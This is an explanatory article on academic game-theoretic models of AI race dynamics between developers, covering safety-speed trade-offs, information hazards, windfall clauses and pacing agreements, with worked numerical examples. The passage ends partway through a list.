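# Academic models of AI race dynamics and cooperation between developers

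## What did the first model of an AI race show?

Academic models of AI race dynamics describe mathematically how developers, the companies or teams that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), compete. Researchers use them to study whether competition makes developers less careful about safety than they would be if they decided together. In this literature, a "race" is a competition in which the developer that finishes first, or stays in front, gains more than the others. Economists had long studied similar races between firms competing for a patent, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) still builds on patent-race papers going back to 1979. In the AI models, unlike in patent races, a careless winner can cause a disaster that harms the losers too.

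The earliest model of an AI race appeared in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, issued it as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit it with first formalizing the "race to the bottom" in AI development. Most later models reuse parts of it.

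### Games, equilibria and the price of care

The model belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as having two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player from every combination of strategies. Players choose simultaneously in a static game, while in a dynamic game some choose after seeing what others did. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

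An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. For example, two developers might each choose to be careful or hasty. Each gets 2 if both are careful and 1 if both are hasty. If only one is hasty, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by being hasty whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for being hasty against a careful rival falls from 3 to 1, the game becomes a stag hunt, which has one equilibrium where both are careful and another where both are hasty. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

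Developers are tempted to rush only if care takes time or money they could have used to move faster. This assumption is the safety-speed trade-off. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this care as testing a system during development, studying its likely social effects, dropping projects that fail a high standard of safety, and delaying releases. Its argument requires only that safety work contribute less to speed than the other things a company could fund.

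The trade-off between safety and speed can start a race to the bottom. If one developer cuts its safety work to go faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. A developer that merely expects its rivals to cut has the same reason. Askell and colleagues ask why this is not the normal state of, say, the pharmaceutical industry, where speed to market is also valuable. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability law and customers there penalize companies for safety failures, which limits how far competition can lower safety.

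### The set-up

Armstrong and colleagues' model has n developers (called teams in the paper). Each has a capability c, drawn at random from the range 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. Each developer chooses a level of safety s between 0, no precautions at all, and 1, total safety. Its score is c − s, so more safety means a lower score. The developer with the highest score builds the first AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

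The number µ sets how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions. If µ is 5, dropping every precaution helps a developer only as much as moving up a fifth of the full range of capability. If µ is 0.5, the least capable developer can overtake a fully safe front-runner by taking a little under half the precautions.

A developer's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every developer. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, a number from 0 to 1. A developer with e = 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a developer regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. The choice of scale matters because a disaster can never be worse than losing to a fully hated rival. Roussel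 and colleagues remove that limit in their own model, arguing that human extinction would be a far greater loss than any strategic gain.

### How much care developers take

The answer depends on what developers know about capabilities, and the paper solves the game for three cases.

**No information.** Here nobody knows any developer's capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the state of AI research when they wrote: organisations knew their resources fairly well and had little idea how hard AI would be. Since all developers are in the same position, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is ε × es/µ. Against this, the developer would have won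 anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it now carries an extra disaster risk of ε. The expected cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

s = µ/(en)

when µ is below en. When µ is at or above en, developers choose full safety, s = 1. The number of rivals enters this calculation only through the cost. In a crowded field a developer will probably lose, so its own precautions will probably never matter, and giving some up is cheap.

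**Private information.** Each developer knows its own capability, x, and nobody else's. It wins if all n − 1 rivals have less, which happens with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The same balancing of gain against cost now leads to

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Safety rises with capability. A weak developer seldom wins, so it risks little by cutting, while a strong one would be gambling with a victory it probably has already. The winner is always the most capable developer, whose capability averages µn/(n + 1). Dividing that by en − e + 1 gives the winner's average safety, and the risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) as long as µ is below en − e + 1. For larger µ it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

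**Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability, and what counts is the leader's lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going just below s − Δ. A win on those terms is worth about s − Δ to it, because that is the probability that its project then succeeds. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Undercutting stops being profitable once s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. So the leader can afford precautions up to

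s = Δ/e

and no further, or full safety if its lead is at least e. Take an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3. The leader's safety is 0.6. To beat it, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3, and it gets exactly that by standing aside (half of 0.6). Had the leader chosen 0.8, the runner-up could have won at just under 0.5, against 0.4 for standing aside, and would have done so.

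The average lead among n developers is µ/(n + 1), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is larger, some leads exceed e, but safety cannot go above 1, so we add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to the formula.

Putting numbers into the three risk formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster.

| Developers (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
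|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Two bitter rivals take every precaution when they have no information, but run a 42% risk of disaster when they have full knowledge of each other. Before anyone knows who is ahead, each has an even chance of winning, so full safety on both sides would be worth 0.50 to each. The equilibrium under full knowledge leaves them worse off, at 0.29 each by the payoff formula that Bova and colleagues give for that case. Competition therefore makes the developers less careful than they would choose to be together. Both would agree to full safety in advance, but neither will keep to it alone once they know the lead is small.

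### Four findings

The most robust result is that risk falls as µ, the weight of capability, rises, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. This holds in all three cases. Near µ = 0, where capability hardly matters, the only equilibrium has no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to change µ, because it depends largely on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

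Lower enmity also reduces risk, because a developer that can accept a rival's success has less reason to gamble to prevent it. Enmity is easier to influence, and the paper mentions building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims as ways to reduce it. It adds in passing that developers on better terms might agree to leave the equilibrium. Researchers have since studied such agreements extensively.

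Adding developers usually increases the risk. With no information, risk is zero while µ is at least en, and it rises once the number of developers, n, makes en larger than µ. In the first row of the table, a third developer would lower everyone's safety from 1 to 0.67. With public information, risk rises instead because the average gap between the top two developers is smaller when there are more of them.

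Adding developers can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72, but at µ = 5 the same change lowers it from 0.03 to 0.013. Only developers below a certain capability cut corners, and a disaster requires one of them to win, which can happen only if every developer is below that line. At µ = 5, the line for two developers is 1.5, and both fall below it 9% of the time. With five developers the line rises to 3, so each is more likely to cut corners, but all five fall below it only about 8% of the time. When they do, the strongest is usually close to the line, where precautions are nearly complete. The absolute risks are small in this case, and the paper gives it little weight as policy, saying that splitting up developers would help only in "very specific situations".

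The model drew attention for its finding about information. No information is the safest of the three cases throughout, because developers cannot react to being behind, or neck and neck, if they don't know it. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from knowing something true. Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and µ, although the paper's abstract states that danger increases the more teams know about each other. At full enmity, private information is at least as safe as public. Public information is safer in the third row of the table, and the formulas give the same order whenever enmity is below 1 and µ is below e. When µ is large, private information is again safer, because it produces a risky winner only if every developer is weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/µⁿ. Public information produces one whenever the top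 two developers are close, and the chance of that shrinks only like 1/µ. Advice to developers on secrecy would therefore depend on quantities that nobody has measured, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also get in the way of trust.

### What the findings rest on

Armstrong and colleagues describe their model as simple and list several possible refinements in a footnote. Its results depend mostly on four of its simplifications.

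In the model, the first team to cross a single finish line takes the prize and the race ends. Askell and colleagues consider the case for such an endpoint speculative and describe instead a perpetual race in which companies compete to stay ahead. That race would still reward speed, especially when the gap between companies is small. They also concede that being first may be worth little, since latecomers can learn from the front-runner's research and often do better. If so, the model's competitive pressure largely disappears.

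Developers in the model choose their safety levels once, all at the same time. The paper suggests reading the equilibrium as the end of a gradual process in which each developer cuts safety slightly in response to the others, but the mathematics doesn't include that process. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a developer's safety effort may change a great deal over time, and may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe that their current work is dangerous. The reader took this as a reason to doubt that knowing one's own progress adds to the risk. The objection is fair, because a developer in the model learns how capable it is but never learns anything about the hazard. Some later models are dynamic. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms choose a speed at every date.

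In this model, the top score always wins. The public-information result depends heavily on this assumption, because the leader keeps its safety low to stop a runner-up from taking the whole prize with a slightly higher score. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, call the assumption strong. They replace it with a chance of winning that grows with the lead, which changes the comparison between private and public information.

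Finally, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. The paper's defence is that a careless developer whose AI arrived first would by definition have won. That holds if the first finished system is the only source of danger, but it does not cover accidents during the race or a loser that later builds its own AI. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption in their own model and list later development by a loser among its limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more its safety depends on the eventual loser.

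## Do more rivals and more information always make a race more dangerous?

The first model's warning about information changes once victory is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, kept most of that model but gave the lower score a chance of winning. Their players are two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Capability, safety and score work as before. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

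exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in score raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, every developer has an equal chance. As m grows without limit, the developer with the highest score becomes certain to win, as in the first model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where luck matters a lot, and high when developers are improving something that already exists.

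Decisiveness (m) matters because it determines how much a developer gains by cutting corners. Suppose two developers know they are equally capable and have chosen the same safety level, s. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, where e is enmity. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now carries an extra risk of ε. The gain and the added risk balance at s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1.

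| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a score lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of two equal rivals (e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when developers have no information or know only their own capability, any nonzero risk always rises with decisiveness. When information is public, they prove only that an infinitely decisive race is riskier than one decided by a coin toss. In their simulations of the public case, risk climbs steeply with decisiveness (m), then dips slightly once m passes about 20.

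### Learning how strong a rival is

Information about a rival has two opposite effects. Developers that discover they are evenly matched compete harder, and developers that discover they are far apart compete less. In the model, at m = 10 and e = 0.9, evenly matched rivals choose a safety of 0.22. If one is ahead by 0.5 in capability, the leader raises its safety to about 0.53 and the laggard lowers its safety to about 0.18. Because the laggard wins only about a fifth of the time, the chance of avoiding disaster still rises from 22% to about 47%.

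Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m. Under public information, most of the danger comes from evenly matched rivals. They raise their safety quickly when m falls, because a small cut in safety no longer improves their chances much. The weak developers that gamble under private information respond more slowly, because the typical rival is well ahead of them and a modest change in m hardly alters their chances. Luck also lets them win more often as m falls. Public information therefore becomes safer faster than private information, and below some level of m it is the safer of the two.

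In simulations with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous case when m, which sets how much a score lead improves the odds of winning, rises above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%, so public information is more dangerous only when a moderate lead nearly guarantees a win. As m approaches zero, developers choose full safety whether or not information is public.

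One early finding still holds: having no information is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. This is of little use for policy because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues say, real states usually have some idea of how to build the technology. They advise disclosing capabilities while a technology is new and its progress uncertain, and being more careful about disclosure near the end of a race. Their model covers a single round of choices, so it omits another use of openness, letting developers check that others are keeping an agreement.

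The paper illustrates the argument with a Cold War example that only loosely fits the model. In the 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of a missile force without showing it. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The paper treats this as a case of private information, but American officials were mistaken about their rival, not just uncertain, and no developer in the model holds false beliefs. The United States also responded by building more missiles, which is different from building them carelessly.

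The atomic bomb is a better example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results on fission in open journals. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and American spending was growing fast. The project later went ahead with its first test even though one of its physicists, Edward Teller, had raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But fear of a German bomb also drove the project, so we can't separate the effect of decisiveness from that of enmity in this case.

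### When the loser's care also counts

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. For instance, both sides may run dangerous tests. They set overall safety equal to γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, where γ runs from 1, the original case, down to 1/2. With no information, each developer's safety falls to 1 − e(1 − γ) times its earlier level, unless it was already choosing full safety with room to spare. At an enmity (e) of 0.9 and equal weights (γ = 1/2), safety falls to 55% of its earlier level.

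Developers take less care because they are free-riding. Part of each developer's care now protects its rival's success, which it barely values if enmity is high. It still bears the full loss of speed from that care, and it benefits from the rival's care whether or not it takes any itself. The weights add up to one, so the loser's system adds no separate danger to the model. With no information, all the added risk comes from weaker incentives. Once developers know something about their capabilities, risk also rises because the loser tends to be the weaker and less careful of the two.

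As in the first model, higher enmity does not make developers more careful in any of these versions. It does the most harm in a decisive race where both sides' safety counts about equally, and even fairly low enmity can then bring the risk close to its maximum.

### More firms sharing the same resources

In the first model, a new developer arrives with its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models an industry whose total resources stay the same when more firms share them. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When more firms share the same resources, they shift some from safety to speed,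 so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

Suppose one firm holds 100 units of resources. With no rivals, its only reason to move a unit from safety to speed is to have AGI earlier. If ten firms hold 10 units each instead, an extra unit of speed also raises a firm's chance of winning and lowers the others' chances, which benefits the firm but not the industry. Its spending on safety protects it only if it wins, which happens about one time in ten. So each firm, and therefore the industry, puts a larger share of its resources into speed than the single firm would.

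Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, a number of firms above which they all race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. This could not happen in the first model, where a disaster counts as 0 and winning is never worth less than that. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the losers if it goes well, and that doom is worth −20 to every firm. With a 30% chance of doom, winning is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If more firms enter and the chance rises to 40%, winning is worth −2, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But losing is worth −8, so as long as somebody is going to build it, each firm still wants to be the one. Dziuda gave the same reason in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago: "Because other firms are racing."

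*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, treating deployment as an investment that firms can time. It uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. Because two quite different models contain such a region, it is less likely to be an accident of one set of formulas. The region exists only if a disaster would also hit firms that held back, and if rivals would deploy without them. The paper finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even under these conditions.

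Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom when the market is below the critical size, but raises it when the market is above that size. A likely reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect and will use some of its extra resources to protect it. A firm that expects to lose from AGI races only to avoid losing more by coming second, and more resources for everyone speed up that race. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

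The type of entrant matters as well as the number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments, partly because private firms may respond by being more careful themselves. In that case an extra developer makes the race safer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the model is still a static game, like the first one.

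### Releasing early, or waiting for a rival to try

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI systems, using a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm's system may be unsafe. If a firm releases in the first period, everyone learns whether its system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. If the firm waits, it can spend the first period on tests, which may miss a problem, and then decide whether to release. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters later.

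Unlike in the models above, a disaster here does not hurt every developer. The firm whose system fails bears part of the harm, society bears the rest, and a rival with a safe system gets the whole market. The benchmark is what the two firms would do if they maximized their joint profit.

Suppose a safe system earns a firm 1 per period when it is alone in the market, an unsafe system costs it 5, and 20% of systems are unsafe. Releasing in the first period then loses 0.2 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5). If tests are perfect, the firms learn nothing from early release that they wouldn't learn from testing, so two firms acting together would wait. But if the first mover keeps 80% of the market, being first is worth an extra 0.3 in the second period, though only if both systems turn out safe, because a rival with an unsafe system would stay out anyway.

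The result depends on how similar the two systems are. If their risks are unrelated, both are safe 64% of the time and the expected gain from being first is 0.19, slightly less than the loss of 0.2. A firm will therefore wait if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects the rival to release early, it will too, because two firms in the market split the first-period loss and bear only 0.1 each. Both firms waiting and both releasing early are therefore equilibria, and Choi and colleagues attribute the early rush to "fear of missing out". If the systems are identical, both are safe 80% of the time and the expected gain rises to 0.24, so each firm releases early whatever it expects from the other. Choi and colleagues take this effect seriously because many AI products are built on a few similar underlying models.

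Similarity can also have the opposite effect when tests are imperfect, because a rival's release then shows a firm whether its own system is safe. Suppose the cost is still 5, but 22% of systems are unsafe, tests catch 80% of the unsafe ones, and the first mover keeps only 60% of the market. With identical systems, the two firms would together earn 0.46 if both released early and 0.38 if both waited. But a firm that releases alone earns only 0.15, while its rival learns from the trial at no cost and earns 0.31. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait, and competition makes them slower than they would be if they decided together.

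In the general case, the firms shift from releasing too early to waiting too long as systems become more likely to be unsafe. At still higher risk, no firm releases in the first period, with or without competition.

"Too long" here means longer than would maximize the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, welfare is usually highest if no firm releases early, so the delay that costs the firms money may be good for everyone else. The model also assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system and that the damage then stops. Firms could not learn from a rival's failed trial if it caused the kind of disaster that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had in mind, which nobody would survive.

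### A laggard with something to gain

In the first model, when capabilities are public, a smaller lead always means more risk. In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a smaller lead can also mean less risk. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or it can deploy either a safer version or a more capable one, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

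When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard does not use a risky version unless it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as in the first model. When enmity is high and the laggard is not far behind, it will use a risky version even while behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those running side by side can win without cheating, and those far behind have given up, but a runner slightly behind the leaders may think cutting a corner is the only way to win. The leader may also deploy early to stop the laggard from doing something worse.

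They also find that safety research can backfire. If researchers make a dangerous technology somewhat safer, a state that had been holding back may decide to use it, which can raise the overall risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements only reduce the risk. States reach that level sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are more willing to deploy risky versions, so fewer of them are holding back.

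### Sharing the prize

Enmity makes these races more dangerous, or at least no safer, and developers might be able to lower it by contract. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a commitment by AI developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added it to the first model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and d measures how bad a developer considers it, on the same scale as enmity, for the money to go to those causes. Developers then behave as if their enmity were

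e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

If the two bitter rivals from the first model, with e = 1, µ = 2 and full knowledge of each other, pledge half the prize to causes with d = 0.2, their effective enmity drops to 0.56. Their risk of disaster falls from 42% to 25%, and each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.49, because the loser now gets something it values and so each has less reason to take risks. If they pledged the whole prize, they would choose full safety. But the pledge would not change their enmity or their behavior if they saw no value in the donations (d = 1).

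A developer might prefer to stay out while the others sign. Bova and colleagues suggest making the clause binding only if every developer joins, so that each compares a race where everyone has signed with one where no one has. They find that joining is more often in a developer's interest when the race is more dangerous, and that developers seldom want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. That result applies only to developers still in the race. A developer that has won may be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to collect. O'Keefe and colleagues had already raised this problem, and the model does not solve it.

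## When would competing developers slow down together?

A windfall clause changes what a developer gets if it loses the race. Developers could also agree directly to take more care. In 2019, Askell and colleagues at OpenAI examined when a developer would have reason to keep such an agreement.

Customers, liability law and regulators limit how far competition lowers safety in other industries, but Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures may be too weak for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex neural network, and the company that built it may not be able to either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because it can't pay out more than it owns. Good regulation would help, but regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write it, and developers can move to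 countries with looser rules.

Weak incentives for safety lead to a race only if developers gain from moving first. Moving later also has advantages, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and enter a market where demand and the law are clearer. Askell and colleagues therefore say that their analysis covers pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage.

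### How much trust cooperation needs

In their model, a developer cooperates if it keeps its safety work at an acceptable level, and defects if it doesn't. Its payoff also depends on its rival:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cooperates** | a | b |
| **Developer defects** | c | d |

Let p be the probability, in the developer's own judgement, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is the better choice if

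pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

which rearranges to p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). Here a − c is what the developer gains by cooperating when its rival does too, and d − b is what it loses by cooperating alone. If both are positive, it should cooperate when p is above (d − b)/(a − c + d − b).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer's payoff is a = 4 if both developers cooperate, b = 0 if only it cooperates, c = 3 if only its rival cooperates and d = 2 if neither does. This game is a stag hunt. Cooperating gains the developer 1 if its rival cooperates and loses it 2 if its rival defects, so it does better by cooperating only if it thinks its rival is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate. If c is 5 instead, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The developer then does better by defecting even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate, so no degree of trust is enough to make it cooperate in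 a single round.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from the inequality, which are trust and the four payoffs. In the stag hunt above, changing any one payoff by one point in favor of cooperation lowers the trust a developer needs from 2/3 to 1/2. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short summary of the paper.

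| Factor | Helpful change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | a rises | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to exchange methods |
| Low exposure | b rises | EU law bars electronics with lead solder, so a maker that switches loses little to one that doesn't |
| Low advantage | c falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard won't fit most devices |
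| Shared downside | d falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up a body to evaluate its own plants |

If defecting against a cooperative rival has a higher payoff than mutual cooperation (c is greater than a), a developer that is sure its rival will cooperate can't be persuaded to cooperate by changes to b or d, because those payoffs apply only when the rival defects. Fines and liability for skipping safety work can persuade it, because they lower c. Repeated interaction has a similar effect, since a developer that defects now may lose its rival's cooperation later. Askell and colleagues therefore think that a single-round analysis is too pessimistic, although they note that very rapid AI progress would leave developers with something closer to a single round.

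It is hard to tell from public statements which game developers are in. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", Fudenberg and Koh report. His answer implies that a is greater than d, which is true in both games. It doesn't show whether a is greater than c, because a developer that planned to cheat on a pause would also want its rivals to join one.

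The paper recommends four strategies for improving the odds:

- correcting false beliefs about the risks of AI and about how far developers' interests conflict
- working together on shared research problems, such as safety benchmarks and datasets
- opening development to outside scrutiny, for example by letting visitors into the lab or paying people to find faults
- rewarding high safety standards and penalizing low ones, through praise, money, law or early access to new computing hardware

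Askell and colleagues recommend increasing openness in small steps, so that neither side has much to gain by defecting at any one stage. Evidence that a developer works carefully raises trust, and the developer can provide it without showing how far ahead it is. This matters because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, developers can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Evidence of care is harder to separate from information about capabilities when the agreement is about speed.

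### Choosing a speed

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets a developer respond when it sees its rival speed up, which the payoff table does not. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and each sees the other's progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard may increase with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

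Before a disaster, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, where α is greater than β. Firms discount future profits at rate r. Suppose they are tied exactly on the threshold. If both pace, which here means moving at speed g so that they stay on it, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. Each unit of current profit is then worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

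If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms also face the hazard, so a unit of current profit is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

where λ is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth. Comparing the two expressions shows that the firms do better by pacing together when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up.

A firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless gains from slowing alone, even briefly, only if λ is above (1 − g)α. The rival's progress hurts the firm either way, so slowing to speed g reduces its growth by that full amount. These two cutoffs divide hazard levels into three regions. The middle column uses one of the paper's cases, in which α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5.

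| Effective hazard (λ) | In this case | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

The effective hazard in this case is 0.9, so both equilibria exist. From a tie, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345. Suppose instead that one firm is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the pace of safety while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and slowing down is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing throughout. If the rival paces once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader.

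In Askell and colleagues' notation, a is 0.370 and b is 0.340. Both c and d are 0.345, because a rival that is behind races in either case. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to pace after catching up. This threshold is low, but the numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured α, β or λ for real developers.

Firms can keep pacing stable by threatening to race. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever if either departs from the pace. A firm that speeds up from a tie makes its rival race at once, so its payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.345. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium, so if one firm races, the other's best response is to race too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing in this way exactly when each values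 it at least as highly as racing.

The threatened punishment is also permanent. Askell and colleagues point out that some forgiveness is useful, because a misread action can otherwise lead to escalating distrust. Firms in this model never misread each other, so permanent punishment does them no harm as long as both keep to the agreement, but real developers would sometimes misread each other's actions.

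Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing to pacing, so cooperation can't help. At an effective hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 to each firm and pacing is still worth 0.40, so even two firms that trusted each other completely would race. The model counts a disaster only as lost profit, and firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace at lower levels of hazard. If firms don't care about that harm, their interests conflict with the public's, and someone other than the firms has to resolve the conflict.

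Some safety research can therefore backfire, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found in a different model. If researchers made it less dangerous to exceed the threshold, cutting the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.4, the firms would go from an equilibrium without risk to a permanent race. Faster growth of the threshold has the opposite effect because it lowers both cutoffs, to 0.2 and 0.4 at g = 0.8.

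An agreement can also come too late. Firms tied slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but beyond a certain distance they keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm can respond to a rival's breakaway only after finding out about it, and AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a lag, L, between developing a model and releasing it. In the paper, a model becomes visible to rivals, earns profits and creates risk only once it is released. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race unseen for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts.

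With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the firms can sustain pacing only if the rival's lag in finding out about a breakaway is no longer than about 0.61, roughly the time a racing firm takes to gain 0.61 units of capability. Pacing is worth 0.40. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival finds out immediately, 0.372 with a lag of 0.2, and 0.410 with a lag of 1.

The lag has this effect only at intermediate hazards. Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is. At or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at any lag, because a firm would not gain by breaking away even if its rival never noticed. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators.

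Faster detection can make matters worse, however, when firms doubt that their rivals will ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh show this in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops developing can't restart and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Each firm also thinks that its rival may be irrational and never stop. In one of their numerical cases, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, but disaster is so likely that this can be enough:

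- With an average delay of 3 units of time, two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous.
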